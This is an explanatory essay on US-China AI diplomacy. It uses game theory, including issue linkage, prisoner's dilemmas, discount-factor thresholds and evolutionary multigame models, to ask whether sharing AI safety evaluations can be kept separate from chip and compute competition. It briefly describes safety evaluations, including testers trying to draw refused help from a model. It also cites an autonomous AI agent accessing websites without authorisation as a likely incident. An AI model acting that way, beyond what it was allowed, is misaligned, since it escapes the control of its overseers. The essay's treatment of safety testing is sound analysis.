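# Can AI safety cooperation between rival powers be separated from their competition over chips and compute?

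## What are the issues between the United States and China on AI, and what does it mean to link them?

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). Their governments compete over chips, data centres and models, but they also hold talks, so far lacking in detail, about how to keep AI systems from causing an accident or attack that neither wants. International relations scholars use the term *issue linkage* when the outcome of one negotiated issue, or the parties' conduct in it, affects another. If the safety talks and the competition over chips are linked in this way, diplomats cannot simply settle one and leave the other for later.

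A few days in November 2026 show the difficulty. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls, which forbid the supply of listed technology to foreign buyers or require a licence for it, to try to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centres outside China. Beijing threatened countermeasures on the 17th. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the 19th. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Beijing's account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI risks and did not mention chip controls. The pledge contained little that a chip dispute could damage, although the two leaders seem to have kept the matters apart. The day after the meeting, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI but, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin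 but offers few results* (2026), gave no details of what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

### What each side wants

The safety talks are new. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House called the wider talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (SI Dialogue) and said they would convene by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026); "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Each government wants early warning if a system in the other country goes wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger for a warning would be an autonomous AI agent accessing websites without authorisation.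 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally setting off a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Beyond the warnings, the two governments' aims differ somewhat. Xi asked for coordination to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). In the trade scholar Cui Fan's reading, Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times, 2026, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said much the same, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits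 Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The United States and China have some common ground on AI risks. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) coded 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked the executive order that supplied much of the American side of the comparison. A document written for a domestic audience is also evidence of what a government or company worries about, but not that it would hand anything over to the other country.

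The two governments want nearly opposite things on chips. Washington restricts them, arguing that the processors behind commercial AI could also strengthen China's military and intelligence services, as Barik explains in *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy*. Trump wants only older chips to go to China, and the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Beijing wants the tightening to stop. "It's very important for China," the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Yet Bessent says that Chinese companies order few H200s while they build up their own chip industry, though he has an interest in saying so.

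Compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity on which developers train and run AI models, is a wider issue than chips because a company can rent it. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Washington wants the November rule to close this route, which Chinese developers want to keep using. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters in China or another restricted country. Nvidia's H100, a standard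 training chip of 2023, rates at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

On access to models, the Chinese side wants a way into the American market. Several Chinese laboratories publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Business Standard reports that they fear Washington will restrict or ban these models on national security grounds. *As Trump basks in summit pomp*, a news analysis of the Shenzhen meeting, reports that the administration is weighing a milder rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

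Rare earths and tariffs need not be connected with AI, but the two countries negotiate over all three together. According to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Washington wants Beijing to ease its curbs on rare-earth minerals and buy more American farm goods. Beijing wants to keep the trade truce, which lowers tariffs and runs out on 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Washington still announced plans in late November for a new 20% tariff on China. China's strength here is its mineral supply. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, according to US Geological Survey figures in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

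The United States and China have similar declared aims on military use of AI. Bessent said that both presidents want a human involved before any major military operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work or how anyone would monitor it.

### What a safety evaluation contains

An agreement to share safety evaluations would go further than an incident channel, because it would cover models that have not yet caused harm. A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things an AI model can do or how well its safeguards hold.

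To test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, testers first specify the danger, such as an intruder of modest skill trying to break into a company's network. They build a simulated network, give the model software tools and a set amount of computing time, and let it attempt the break-in many times. They record how far each attempt got and compare the results with those of human professionals. Someone then has to judge, ideally against a threshold fixed beforehand, whether the developer may release the model and with what protections. In a test of safeguards, the testers instead try to get the model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The results of both kinds of test depend a good deal on how hard the testers try, because poor instructions or missing tools make a model look safer than it is. Specialists call drawing out a model's full ability *elicitation*.

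"Sharing" an evaluation can mean four different things. Two governments might exchange methods, including the tasks, scoring rules and advice on elicitation, without learning how each other's models performed. They might exchange results, such as the share of simulated break-ins that a model completed. The recipient then learns something about the rival's capability but has to trust the figure. They might allow access to the model, which removes part of that doubt because foreign testers can set their own tasks, most likely through an interface that the developer controls. Or they might test jointly, with teams from both countries agreeing on the tasks, running them together and seeing the same records.

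I have the order running from little contact to much, which is not the same as from harmless to dangerous.

A detailed guide to elicitation may help a competitor more than a score alone would. Sharing at any of the four levels may carry a *leakage cost*, which is what the sharing state loses when its safety information helps a rival compete. Relatedly, Triolo expects the durability of the incident channel to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

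### Mixed motives

The harm from leakage makes sharing a *mixed-motive game*, in which the parties gain from cooperating but also have some reason to hold back or cheat. Suppose each government either shares an evaluation in full or withholds the valuable parts, and must choose without knowing the other's choice. The table ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American rank first and the Chinese rank second.

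| | China shares | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US withholds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

With these ranks the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If China shares, the United States does better by withholding (4 instead of 3), since it learns China's findings and reveals none of its own. If China withholds, the United States still does better by withholding (2 instead of 1). The same is true for China, so both withhold and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Wanting the deal is therefore not enough. Each side also needs a reason to expect that cheating now will leave it worse off later.

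Exchanging the 3s and the 4s turns the game into a *stag hunt*, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though any one of them could leave to chase a hare. Mutual sharing is then the best outcome for both governments, so neither wants to cheat a partner who shares. But each will still withhold if it expects the other to withhold, so the obstacle to sharing is mistrust.

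If we swap the 2s and 3s in the original table instead, both sides prefer no deal to mutual sharing. This game is called *deadlock*. Strictly, it is not a mixed-motive game, because a treaty would produce no joint gain. Only a change in how the two sides value the outcomes could make a deal worthwhile.

Public statements are weak evidence of which of these games describes AI safety, since a government in any of them might praise cooperation. The two governments may also rank the outcomes differently. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's report that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A leader may well fear leakage more than a follower does, and if the leader ranks the outcomes as in deadlock, its reluctance alone is enough to stop the exchange. Chip sales look closer to deadlock than safety does, because Trump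 said he would accept no chips going to China at all and Chinese orders are few. But Beijing's threat of countermeasures suggests that it does want the chips.

### Connecting the games

Each issue has its own table, and a linkage connects the tables. Diplomats linked issues long before anyone had a theory of linkage. Three articles in the journal *World Politics* did much to shape the concept. Ernst Haas, in *Why Collaborate?* (1980), distinguished tactical linkage, where a negotiator ties unrelated issues together for leverage, from substantive linkage, where shared knowledge persuades the parties that the issues belong together. Arthur Stein, in *The Politics of Linkage* (1980), used two-by-two games like the one above to work out when linking issues changes what states do. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), treated linkage as one of the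 ways one game affects another, and noted that it can obstruct agreement as well as help it.

*Payoff linkage* exists when what a state gains or loses on one issue depends on the outcome of another, whether or not anyone wants the two to be linked. If American testers shared their guide to elicitation, a Chinese laboratory short of compute may be able to do little with it, while one with a large rented cluster might use it to get more out of its next model. The chip rule therefore changes what the United States stands to lose by sharing the guide, even if no official in either country ever mentions the two together. Haas's substantive linkage is similar, but it depends on what the parties understand, whereas payoff linkage can operate before anyone has noticed it.

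*Enforcement linkage* is a deliberate threat to answer a breach in one issue by withdrawing cooperation in another. Beijing might warn, for example, that it will stop reporting AI incidents if Washington tightens chip controls again. China has already gone beyond warnings with minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for chip curbs, according to The Straits Times, and it later suspended the ban under the trade truce. Its Commerce Ministry said that the November 2026 rule breached understandings between the two presidents. A week later the ministry nonetheless extended the suspension to 27 January, so China could still reinstate the ban but has not done so.

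In an *exchange linkage*, one side concedes on one issue in return for a concession on another. Axelrod and Keohane gave the example of American economic aid to Egypt in return for support of American policy in the Middle East. For AI, Washington might license more H200 chips if Beijing let American testers examine its strongest models before release. Such a promise can become a threat when one party delivers slowly. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* that China has learned to carry out its promises step by step, and it can still withhold whatever it has not yet delivered.

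*Insulation* is a decision by both sides to keep cooperating on one issue whatever happens in the others. Bessent described the military pledge in roughly these terms when he said that it had "nothing to do with competition". But his statement commits only one of the two governments, and the pledge has no procedure behind it, so it has barely been tested yet. Insulation is also limited because it covers only what governments do on purpose. Even if both promise never to suspend the incident channel over a chip dispute, the supply of chips could still change the value of a leaked testing method.

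## When can one issue be analysed on its own?

An analyst who studies an evaluation-sharing agreement without also studying chips assumes four things. The first is that a government's gains from evaluations and from compute add up, so neither depends on the other. The second is that neither government makes its conduct on one issue depend on its rival's conduct on the other. The third is that the two issues do not draw on the same limited resource, such as political support at home, officials' time or the capacity to verify an agreement. The fourth is that a rival learns nothing about a government's intentions on evaluations from its actions on chips.

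Any of these can fail while the others hold. For instance, two issues with additive payoffs may still become linked if someone threatens to make one depend on the other.

### Payoffs that add up

Let E stand for what the two governments do about evaluations and K for what they do about compute. One government's total payoff is then

total payoff = u(E) + u(K) + i(E, K)

where u(E) is what the evaluation issue is worth to it by itself, u(K) is the same for compute, and i(E, K) is the *interaction term*, which covers everything that depends on the combination. The payoffs are separable if the interaction term is zero for every combination.

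Suppose the payoffs are separable and the two governments choose only once, on both issues at the same time. A *Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which neither government could do better by changing its own choices alone. A government that changes course on both issues gains the sum of what the two changes would bring separately. If changing both would leave it better off, at least one of the changes must be a gain by itself, and the government would make that change whatever it did about the other issue. The equilibria of the combined game are therefore just the combinations of an equilibrium in evaluations with an equilibrium in compute, so the two games can be solved separately.

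### An example with a leakage cost

The numbers in the following example are illustrative, because nobody has measured what these outcomes are worth to either government. The example also treats the two governments as identical, which they are not. In the evaluation game, each side either shares or withholds, and c is what a side loses through leakage if it shares. The American payoff is listed first.

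| Evaluations | China shares | China withholds |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | 3 − c, 3 − c | −c, 3.5 |
| US withholds | 3.5, −c | 1, 1 |

In the compute game, a government that restrains itself limits both its own build-up and its efforts to obstruct the other side's, while a government that competes limits neither.

| Compute | China restrains | China competes |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5.5 |
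| US competes | 5.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The compute game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by competing, whether the other side cooperates (5.5 instead of 3) or competes (1 instead of 0).

What kind of game evaluations are depends on c. Withholding is always the better choice for one government alone, since 3.5 is more than 3 − c and 1 is more than −c. But mutual sharing beats mutual withholding only if 3 − c is greater than 1, that is, if c is below 2. The evaluation game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 2 and deadlock above it. (At exactly 2 the two sides are indifferent.)

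Now let c depend on compute. It is zero as long as both governments restrain themselves, because a rival that is not racing has little use for what it learns, and it takes some positive value as soon as either of them competes. The interaction term is then −c for a government that shares while the compute race is on, and zero otherwise. Adding up the two tables gives each government's total when both act alike:

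| Total for each side | Both restrain in compute | Both compete in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Both share evaluations | 6 | 4 − c |
| Both withhold evaluations | 4 | 2 |

Moving from withholding to sharing is worth 2 to each side under restraint and 2 − c under competition. If payoffs were separable, the two gains would be equal. If c is 3 during a race, the same agreement that gave each government 2 under restraint leaves each 1 worse off. An analyst who had only the evaluation table, filled in during a period of restraint, would still recommend the agreement during a race, when both sides should refuse it.

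This problem does not appear in the one-shot equilibrium. Withholding and competing is each government's best choice at every value of c, so the prediction for a single round is the same with or without the interaction term. But the interaction does change whether there is a better outcome for the two sides to negotiate towards.

Each issue also affects the other. Moving from competition to restraint is worth 2 to each government if both withhold their evaluations, and 2 + c if both share them, because restraint then also removes the leakage cost. A government that shares its evaluations with a rival therefore has more reason to want a compute agreement than one that withholds them.

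In practice, the payoffs from sharing a detailed guide to elicitation are almost certainly not separable from the payoffs from chips. A bare warning that a system has gone wrong should come closer to being separable. Leakage is also the only interaction in the example. A race might well make safety information more valuable, if hurried developers make more mistakes, and that would push the interaction term in the opposite direction.

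### Threats, shared limits and signals

Repetition can connect two issues even if their payoffs simply add up. Suppose c is zero and the governments meet repeatedly. A government that cheats on compute gains 2.5 at once (5.5 instead of 3), then loses 2 in every later round if restraint collapses. If its rival instead threatens to end cooperation on both issues after a breach of either, a government that cheats may as well cheat on both. It then gains 3 at once but loses 4 in every later round. The immediate gain is now smaller than one round's loss, whereas it was larger when compute was handled separately. Some governments that would have cheated in that case will therefore cooperate on both issues, depending on how much they value later rounds.

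This is an equilibrium that neither game has by itself, but the equilibria of the separate games remain too. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) reports from earlier theoretical work that if players follow an equilibrium of each repeated game in isolation, the result is also an equilibrium of the games played together. So analysing repeated play on one issue finds outcomes that are possible, but it may miss others. However, when the same two partners play identical, symmetric games, full cooperation is possible in the combined game only if it is possible in each game separately. Pooling the threats helps in the example because the temptation to cheat differs between evaluations and compute.

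Rossetti and colleagues also give an exact test for whether a player treats two games as independent. They describe a player by its probability of cooperating in each game, given what its partner did in both games in the last round. The player treats the games as independent if its probability of cooperating in each game depends only on the partner's last move in that game. In the running case, if China shared its evaluations in the last round, Washington would have to be equally likely to share its own whether China had competed on compute or shown restraint.

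Chips and minerals fail this test, as China's gallium ban showed. The test cannot yet be applied to evaluations, because the two governments have not agreed to share any. Even if they shared evaluations for years and Beijing never stopped over a chip dispute, the reason would be unclear. Beijing might be treating the issues as independent, or Washington might have held back on chips because it expected Beijing to stop sharing if it didn't.

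A shared limit on concessions can also prevent two issues from being analysed separately. The argument for solving separable games one at a time depends on each government being able to combine any evaluation policy with any compute policy. Suppose instead that each government can get only one concession past its domestic opponents. The governments then cannot agree to both sharing and restraint, which would be worth 6 to each side. They can have restraint without sharing, worth 4, or sharing without restraint, worth 4 − c. Each issue still looks the same when analysed alone, so a government's two negotiating teams could each bring home a deal that it could ratify only by dropping the other.

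Venkateswaran and Gokhale (2019) make a similar point about climate summits in *Evolutionary dynamics of complex multiple games*. A leader plays one game with other nations and another with the electorate at home, which may have to bear the cost of what the leader agrees abroad. The same electorates and legislatures would judge both a chip concession and an evaluation agreement. The capacity to verify agreements is probably a shared limit too. Somebody has to find out how much computing power a data centre supplies to a Chinese company, and somebody has to judge whether testers gave a model enough computing time and the right tools. Few people can do either job, and some of them could do both. It is hard to say how tight these limits are, but a modest exchange of test results would strain them less than a programme of joint testing.

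Finally, a state's actions on one issue can reveal its intentions on the other. Suppose, again with invented figures, that Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to honour an evaluation agreement or to cheat. An honest Washington would tighten chip controls with a probability of 40%, and a dishonest one with a probability of 80%. If Washington then tightens controls, Beijing should lower its estimate of the probability that Washington is honest from one half to one third, since 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) is one third. If both kinds of Washington were 80% likely to tighten controls, the estimate would stay at one half.

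A hostile act on chips therefore damages trust on safety only to the extent that a government that meant to cheat on safety would be more likely to commit it than one that did not. American officials say openly that they want to keep their lead, and Beijing presumably expects more controls from any administration, whatever its view of AI risks. Beijing therefore learns little about whether Washington would cheat on safety from controls it already expected. It would learn more from a control that broke a recent understanding between the two presidents, which is how China's Commerce Ministry described the November rule.

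### What evolutionary models find

Evolutionary game theorists have asked a related question: if everyone in a population plays two games at once, can a researcher predict where each game will end up by studying it alone? In their models, many players meet at random, and a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average. Biologists interpret this spread as reproduction, and social scientists interpret it as learning by imitation.

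The usual starting point is to assume that payoffs are additive. In Hashimoto (2013), *Multigame Effect in Finite Populations Induces Strategy Linkage Between Two Games*, a player's reward is what it earns in one game plus what it earns in the other, with no interaction term. Earlier work that Hashimoto summarises found that if each game has only two strategies and the population is very large, both games end where they would have ended alone. If the games have more than two strategies, one game can change the outcome of the other, and can even destabilise an equilibrium that was stable by itself.

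The reason is that successful strategies carry others along with them. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical reciprocity in interacting games*, derive an equation that shows the mechanism for two games in which players either cooperate or defect. In simplified notation, the share of players who cooperate in game 1 changes at the rate

C₁ × D₁ × (advantage of cooperating in game 1) + (CC × DD − CD × DC) × (advantage of cooperating in game 2)

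C₁ and D₁ are the shares of cooperators and defectors in game 1. CC is the share of players who cooperate in both games, CD the share who cooperate in game 1 and defect in game 2, and so on. If half the population cooperates in both games and the other half defects in both, the bracket in front of game 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.25. If defectors do better than cooperators in game 2, the players who defect in both games become more common, and cooperation in game 1 falls faster than game 1 alone would cause. If the four types are equally common, the bracket is zero and game 2 has no influence.

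Population geneticists call the set of states in which the bracket is zero the *Wright manifold*. On it, an observer who knows how a player behaves in one game learns nothing about how it behaves in the other. This is the population version of the condition that chip policy should reveal nothing about safety. *A Geometric Embedding Approach to Multiple Games and Multiple Populations* (2024) restates the general result that the combined dynamics split into independent games if the population starts on the Wright manifold, but generally do not if it starts elsewhere.

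When Venkateswaran and Gokhale combined two games of two strategies each, they could recover the separate games from the result. When they combined rock-paper-scissors, which has three strategies, with a three-player game that has two, both games still reached the same equilibria as they would have alone, but by different routes. They also paired rock-paper-scissors with a four-player game that has three strategies and four stable equilibria. From one of the three starting points they followed, the four-player game reached a different equilibrium from the one it would have reached alone. In a model of lionesses that both defend a territory and hunt in groups, cooperative hunting died out from one starting point, although the hunting game alone would have preserved it.

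Putting the options on a sliding scale does not make it possible to analyse one issue on its own. *On the importance of evolving phenotype distributions on evolutionary diversification* studies players who choose how much to contribute in several games at once. It reports that the individual games do not predict the joint dynamics, even when the payoffs are additive.

Whether one game can be analysed on its own also depends on who meets whom. In Liang and colleagues' model, a player deciding whether to copy another's move in one game also gives weight to what that player earned in the other. This made no difference to the stable outcomes in a population where everyone meets everyone, but it made a large difference on a grid where players meet only their neighbours. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent route towards cooperation in interacting games*, set the reward for mutual cooperation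 at 1 and raised the reward for exploiting a cooperator. With independent games, cooperators died out once that reward passed about 1.04. When players judged each game entirely by earnings in the other, nearly everyone cooperated up to a reward of 2.

The mechanism does not carry over directly to two governments, because Washington and Beijing are not drawn at random from a population and do not multiply when they do well. The grid result in particular requires players to have neighbours. Hashimoto found that in a finite population even two unrelated two-strategy games tend to become linked, and that this tendency is stronger in smaller populations. But his derivation assumes a fairly large population, so extrapolating the result to two players would be unjustified.

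The point about the number of strategies is more useful, because a game whose only options are "share" and "withhold" is in the class that is easiest to separate. Real governments have at least four levels of sharing, and they could share generously or grudgingly at each. The evolutionary results show that finding two simple games separable is poor evidence that more complicated versions would be, though they do not prove that a richer evaluation game would depend on compute.

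### One-issue analysis as an approximation

Wang and colleagues regard modelling a single game as reasonable only when the games evolve independently. This standard is fair for predicting the exact path of a population but too strict for a negotiator. Hardly any two issues between the United States and China would meet it, and analysing issues together has serious problems of its own.

One of these is the size of a combined analysis. Rossetti and colleagues need two probabilities to describe a simple strategy in one repeated game, but eight for two games with the same partner. The number of possible outcomes in a round rises from 4 to 16. If two governments each had two options on each of six issues, there would be 4,096 possible outcomes, and an analyst would have to estimate the value of each one to each government. Nobody could do that with any confidence. An analyst who guesses at thousands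 of interactions between issues may easily end up further from the truth than one who leaves out the small ones.

Let r be the difference between the highest and lowest values that the interaction term can take. If an analyst ignores the interaction and compares two outcomes on evaluations, with compute held fixed, the comparison is wrong by at most r. A conclusion is therefore safe if it rests on a margin larger than r. In the example, r equals c, and the separate analysis puts mutual sharing ahead of mutual withholding by 2. If c is 0.3, the true margin is 1.7, and the analyst only slightly overstates the gain from sharing. If c is 1.8, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the gain is only 0.2, which the cost of running the tests could cancel out. If c is 2.5, mutual withholding is better than mutual sharing by 0.5, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

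Even when the interaction is large, one issue can be analysed on its own if the other does not change. If an analyst knows that the two governments will keep competing on compute for as long as the agreement lasts, they can put the current value of c into the evaluation table and ignore compute from then on. This is still a one-issue analysis, with compute held fixed, and it is probably how most officials think about the matter.

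Neither shortcut protects against threats or signals, because these can change what a government does without changing how much it values any outcome. Threats and signals are least dangerous when both sides have insulated the evaluation agreement, expect each other to keep it insulated, and had already expected each other's chip policies.

By these standards, an analyst could reasonably study a one-off exchange of test results, finished within a few months, without paying much attention to chips. But if an exchange of elicitation methods was meant to run for years, Washington could rewrite its chip rules several times in that period, and the analyst would have to allow for c starting below 2 and later rising to 2 or above.

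## Does making safety conditional on chips protect cooperation or destroy it?

It can do either. If each government threatens to stop sharing safety evaluations when the other breaks a compute agreement, both have more to lose from a breach. But a breach would then also end the evaluation exchange, which might otherwise have survived. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how much the two governments value future cooperation.

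Economists have studied this kind of linkage among companies. Corwin Edwards argued in 1955 that large firms that meet in many markets compete less fiercely in each, because an attack in one invites retaliation in the others. Bernheim and Whinston examined this idea with repeated games in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990) and found that contact across markets helps firms collude under some conditions but not all. Unlike two governments sharing safety tests, colluding firms cooperate at their customers' expense, but the incentives are similar because no court will enforce either kind of agreement.

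### How patient a government has to be

A prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs. T (temptation) is what a government gets by cheating while the other cooperates, R (reward) is what each gets if both cooperate, P (punishment) is what each gets if both cheat, and S (the "sucker's payoff") is what a government gets by cooperating while the other cheats. The payoffs are ranked T > R > P > S.

The *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts relative to this one. A payoff of 1 in every round from now on is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

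Suppose both governments cooperate until one of them cheats, and then never cooperate again. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*. A government that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ). If it cheats, it gets T now and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). It will therefore keep the agreement if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

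δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus what the cheat loses in each later round. S does not appear because a government deciding whether to be the first to cheat compares only the outcomes in which its partner cooperates now and retaliates afterwards.

In the evaluation game without leakage (c = 0), T is 3.5, R is 3 and P is 1, so sharing can last if δ is at least 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. In the compute game, T is 5.5, with R and P unchanged, so restraint can last only if δ is at least 2.5/4.5, or about 0.556. Compute restraint is harder to sustain because the immediate gain from cheating, T − R, is five times as large.

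A government's δ depends on its patience and on how likely it thinks the next round is to take place. If Washington values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's but sees a 20% chance that the arrangement will lapse before then, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Shorter rounds raise δ. A δ of 0.5 per year equals about 0.84 per quarter, so the same agreement would be easier to keep if governments exchanged evaluations every three months and could detect cheating within that time.

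### One threat for two agreements

Now return to the threat to end both agreements after a breach of either, under which a government that cheats does so on both. Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, set out this case for a "hard" and an "easy" prisoner's dilemma played by the same two partners, which here are compute and evaluations. Adding the gains and losses across the two games gives the pooled condition:

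δ ≥ (0.5 + 2.5)/(2.5 + 4.5) = 3/7, or about 0.429

This lies between the two separate thresholds. The table below compares the value of keeping each agreement with the value of cheating on it at three levels of δ.

| δ | Evaluations alone: keep / cheat | Compute alone: keep / cheat | Both under one threat: keep / cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.29 / 3.93 | 4.29 / 5.93 | 8.57 / 9.86 |
| 0.5 | 6 / 4.5 | 6 / 6.5 | 12 / 11 |
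| 0.6 | 7.5 / 5 | 7.5 / 7 | 15 / 12 |

When δ is 0.3, the agreement to share evaluations would last by itself, but the agreement to restrain compute would not. If the two are linked, each government gains more by breaking both than by keeping both, so sharing fails too and each gets 2 a round instead of 4. When δ is 0.5, restraint still fails by itself, because keeping it is worth 0.5 less than breaking it. But keeping the sharing agreement is worth 1.5 more than breaking it, which is enough to cover the shortfall, so both agreements last if they are linked. When δ is 0.6, each agreement lasts by itself and linking them is unnecessary.

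Tying safety to chips therefore harms cooperation when δ, the weight a government places on the future, is between 0.2 and 0.429, and helps when δ is between 0.429 and 0.556. Two governments that knew each other's δ would avoid tying the issues in the harmful range, but neither can observe the other's δ, and either might overestimate it.

The harmful range also depends on timing. In the calculation, each government acts on both issues at the same time, but export controls are public. If Beijing sees Washington's new chip rule before the next exchange of evaluations, it can immediately withhold its own. Washington then gets 6.5 (5.5 from compute and 1 from evaluations) instead of the 9 it would get by cheating on both together. It also gets 6.5 if it keeps its word on compute and cheats only on evaluations. Either way it gains 0.5 now and loses 4 in every later round, so the joint deal needs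 a δ of only 0.5/4.5, or about 0.111, which is lower than sharing needs by itself. Montez and colleagues find that the tie has no harmful range if the hard game comes first and both players see its outcome. This would work for a published export control, but not for a data centre built in secret.

### What leakage does to the thresholds

If the compute race continues, leakage cuts the reward for mutual sharing from 3 to 3 − c. Sharing by itself then needs

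δ ≥ (0.5 + c)/2.5

When c is 0.5, the threshold doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and when c is 1, it rises to 0.6. When c is 2, the threshold reaches 1, which no government's δ can meet.

The joint deal still needs only 0.429, because the cost c doesn't enter the calculation. Mutual restraint removes the leakage, so each government still gets 6 a round. The most profitable breach is still to cheat on both issues, and a government that withholds its evaluations leaks nothing.

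In the next table, "insulated" means sharing can last even while the compute race continues. "Joint only" means it can last only when combined with compute restraint, and "neither" means it cannot last in either case. The table assumes the governments act on both issues at once.

| δ | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 1 | c = 1.8 | c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | neither | neither | neither | neither | neither |
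| 0.3 | insulated | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| 0.4 | insulated | insulated | neither | neither | neither |
| 0.5 | insulated | insulated | joint only | joint only | joint only |
| 0.7 | insulated | insulated | insulated | joint only | joint only |
| 0.95 | insulated | insulated | insulated | insulated | joint only |

An agreement to share evaluations can therefore survive tighter export controls if c is at most 2.5δ − 0.5. For two governments with a δ of 0.5, the limit is 0.75. Exchanging only test results might keep c within that limit, while exchanging a guide to elicitation might push c above it.

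Where the table has "insulated" and δ is at least 0.429, a joint deal would also last, and it would be worth more (6 a round instead of 4 − c). Once c passes about 0.57, the joint deal can also last with less patience than sharing alone requires. This goes against the usual diplomatic instinct to start with the small agreement and leave the big one for later. When leakage is high, the small agreement may be harder to keep, though it is no doubt still easier to negotiate.

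Leakage also makes the threat more believable. If c is zero and Washington breaks a compute agreement, mutual sharing is still worth 2 a round more to Beijing than mutual withholding. Beijing would hurt itself by carrying out its threat, and Washington might reasonably expect it not to. If c is above 2, the evaluation game during a race is deadlock, so Beijing would want to stop sharing anyway. At a c of 1 and a δ of 0.5, both would prefer to go on sharing, but each would be too tempted to cheat for the exchange to last. Payoff linkage then has the same effect as enforcement linkage without either side making a threat.

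### Substitutes and complements

Bernheim and Whinston showed that, for identical firms with constant returns to scale, a joint threat across identical games does not make cooperation easier to sustain. Two copies of the compute game need a δ of 0.556 whether or not one threat covers both, because neither has a surplus incentive to cooperate that could offset a shortfall in the other.

Spagnolo (1999), in *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition*, showed that this result depends on players valuing each extra unit of payoff equally. Suppose instead that a government values a total payoff at its natural logarithm, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last. With two copies of the compute game, restraint on one issue requires a δ of at least 0.462 if restraint on the other continues regardless, and 0.412 if restraint on the other is already lost. A single threat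 covering both issues lowers the requirement to 0.356. A government with a δ of 0.4 would therefore keep both agreements if they were linked, but neither if they were separate.

If a government has diminishing returns, a loss on one issue hurts more when it is already losing on the other, so being punished on both at once hurts more than the two punishments would separately. Cheating on both at once is also less rewarding, because the second gain adds less than the first. Spagnolo proves that a joint threat never makes cooperation harder for such players, and that the same holds for any games whose payoffs are *substitutes*, meaning that a player who does well in one cares less about the other. His evidence for diminishing returns comes from company managers, who try to smooth their profits, and governments in a technology race may be different. If leaders believe that a decisive lead in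 AI is worth far more than two modest ones, their returns increase and the argument no longer applies.

In the example with leakage, sharing and restraint are *complements*, since each is worth more to a government that also has the other. Spagnolo also studied agreements between governments, and found that tying complements together makes them harder to enforce. The example shows why. Starting from full cooperation, losing restraint alone lowers a government's payoff by 2 + c a round, and losing sharing alone lowers it by 2. These losses add up to 4 + c, but losing both together lowers the payoff by only 4.

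If c is large, the separate threats are stronger in theory but not in practice, because the injured government would have to keep sharing during the race and suffer the harm from leakage. Spagnolo proposes delegating the issues to independent national agencies whose aims differ from their governments'. An agency that cared only about safety might keep sharing when its government would not. That would help protect the exchange, although leaked information would still reach the rival's developers.

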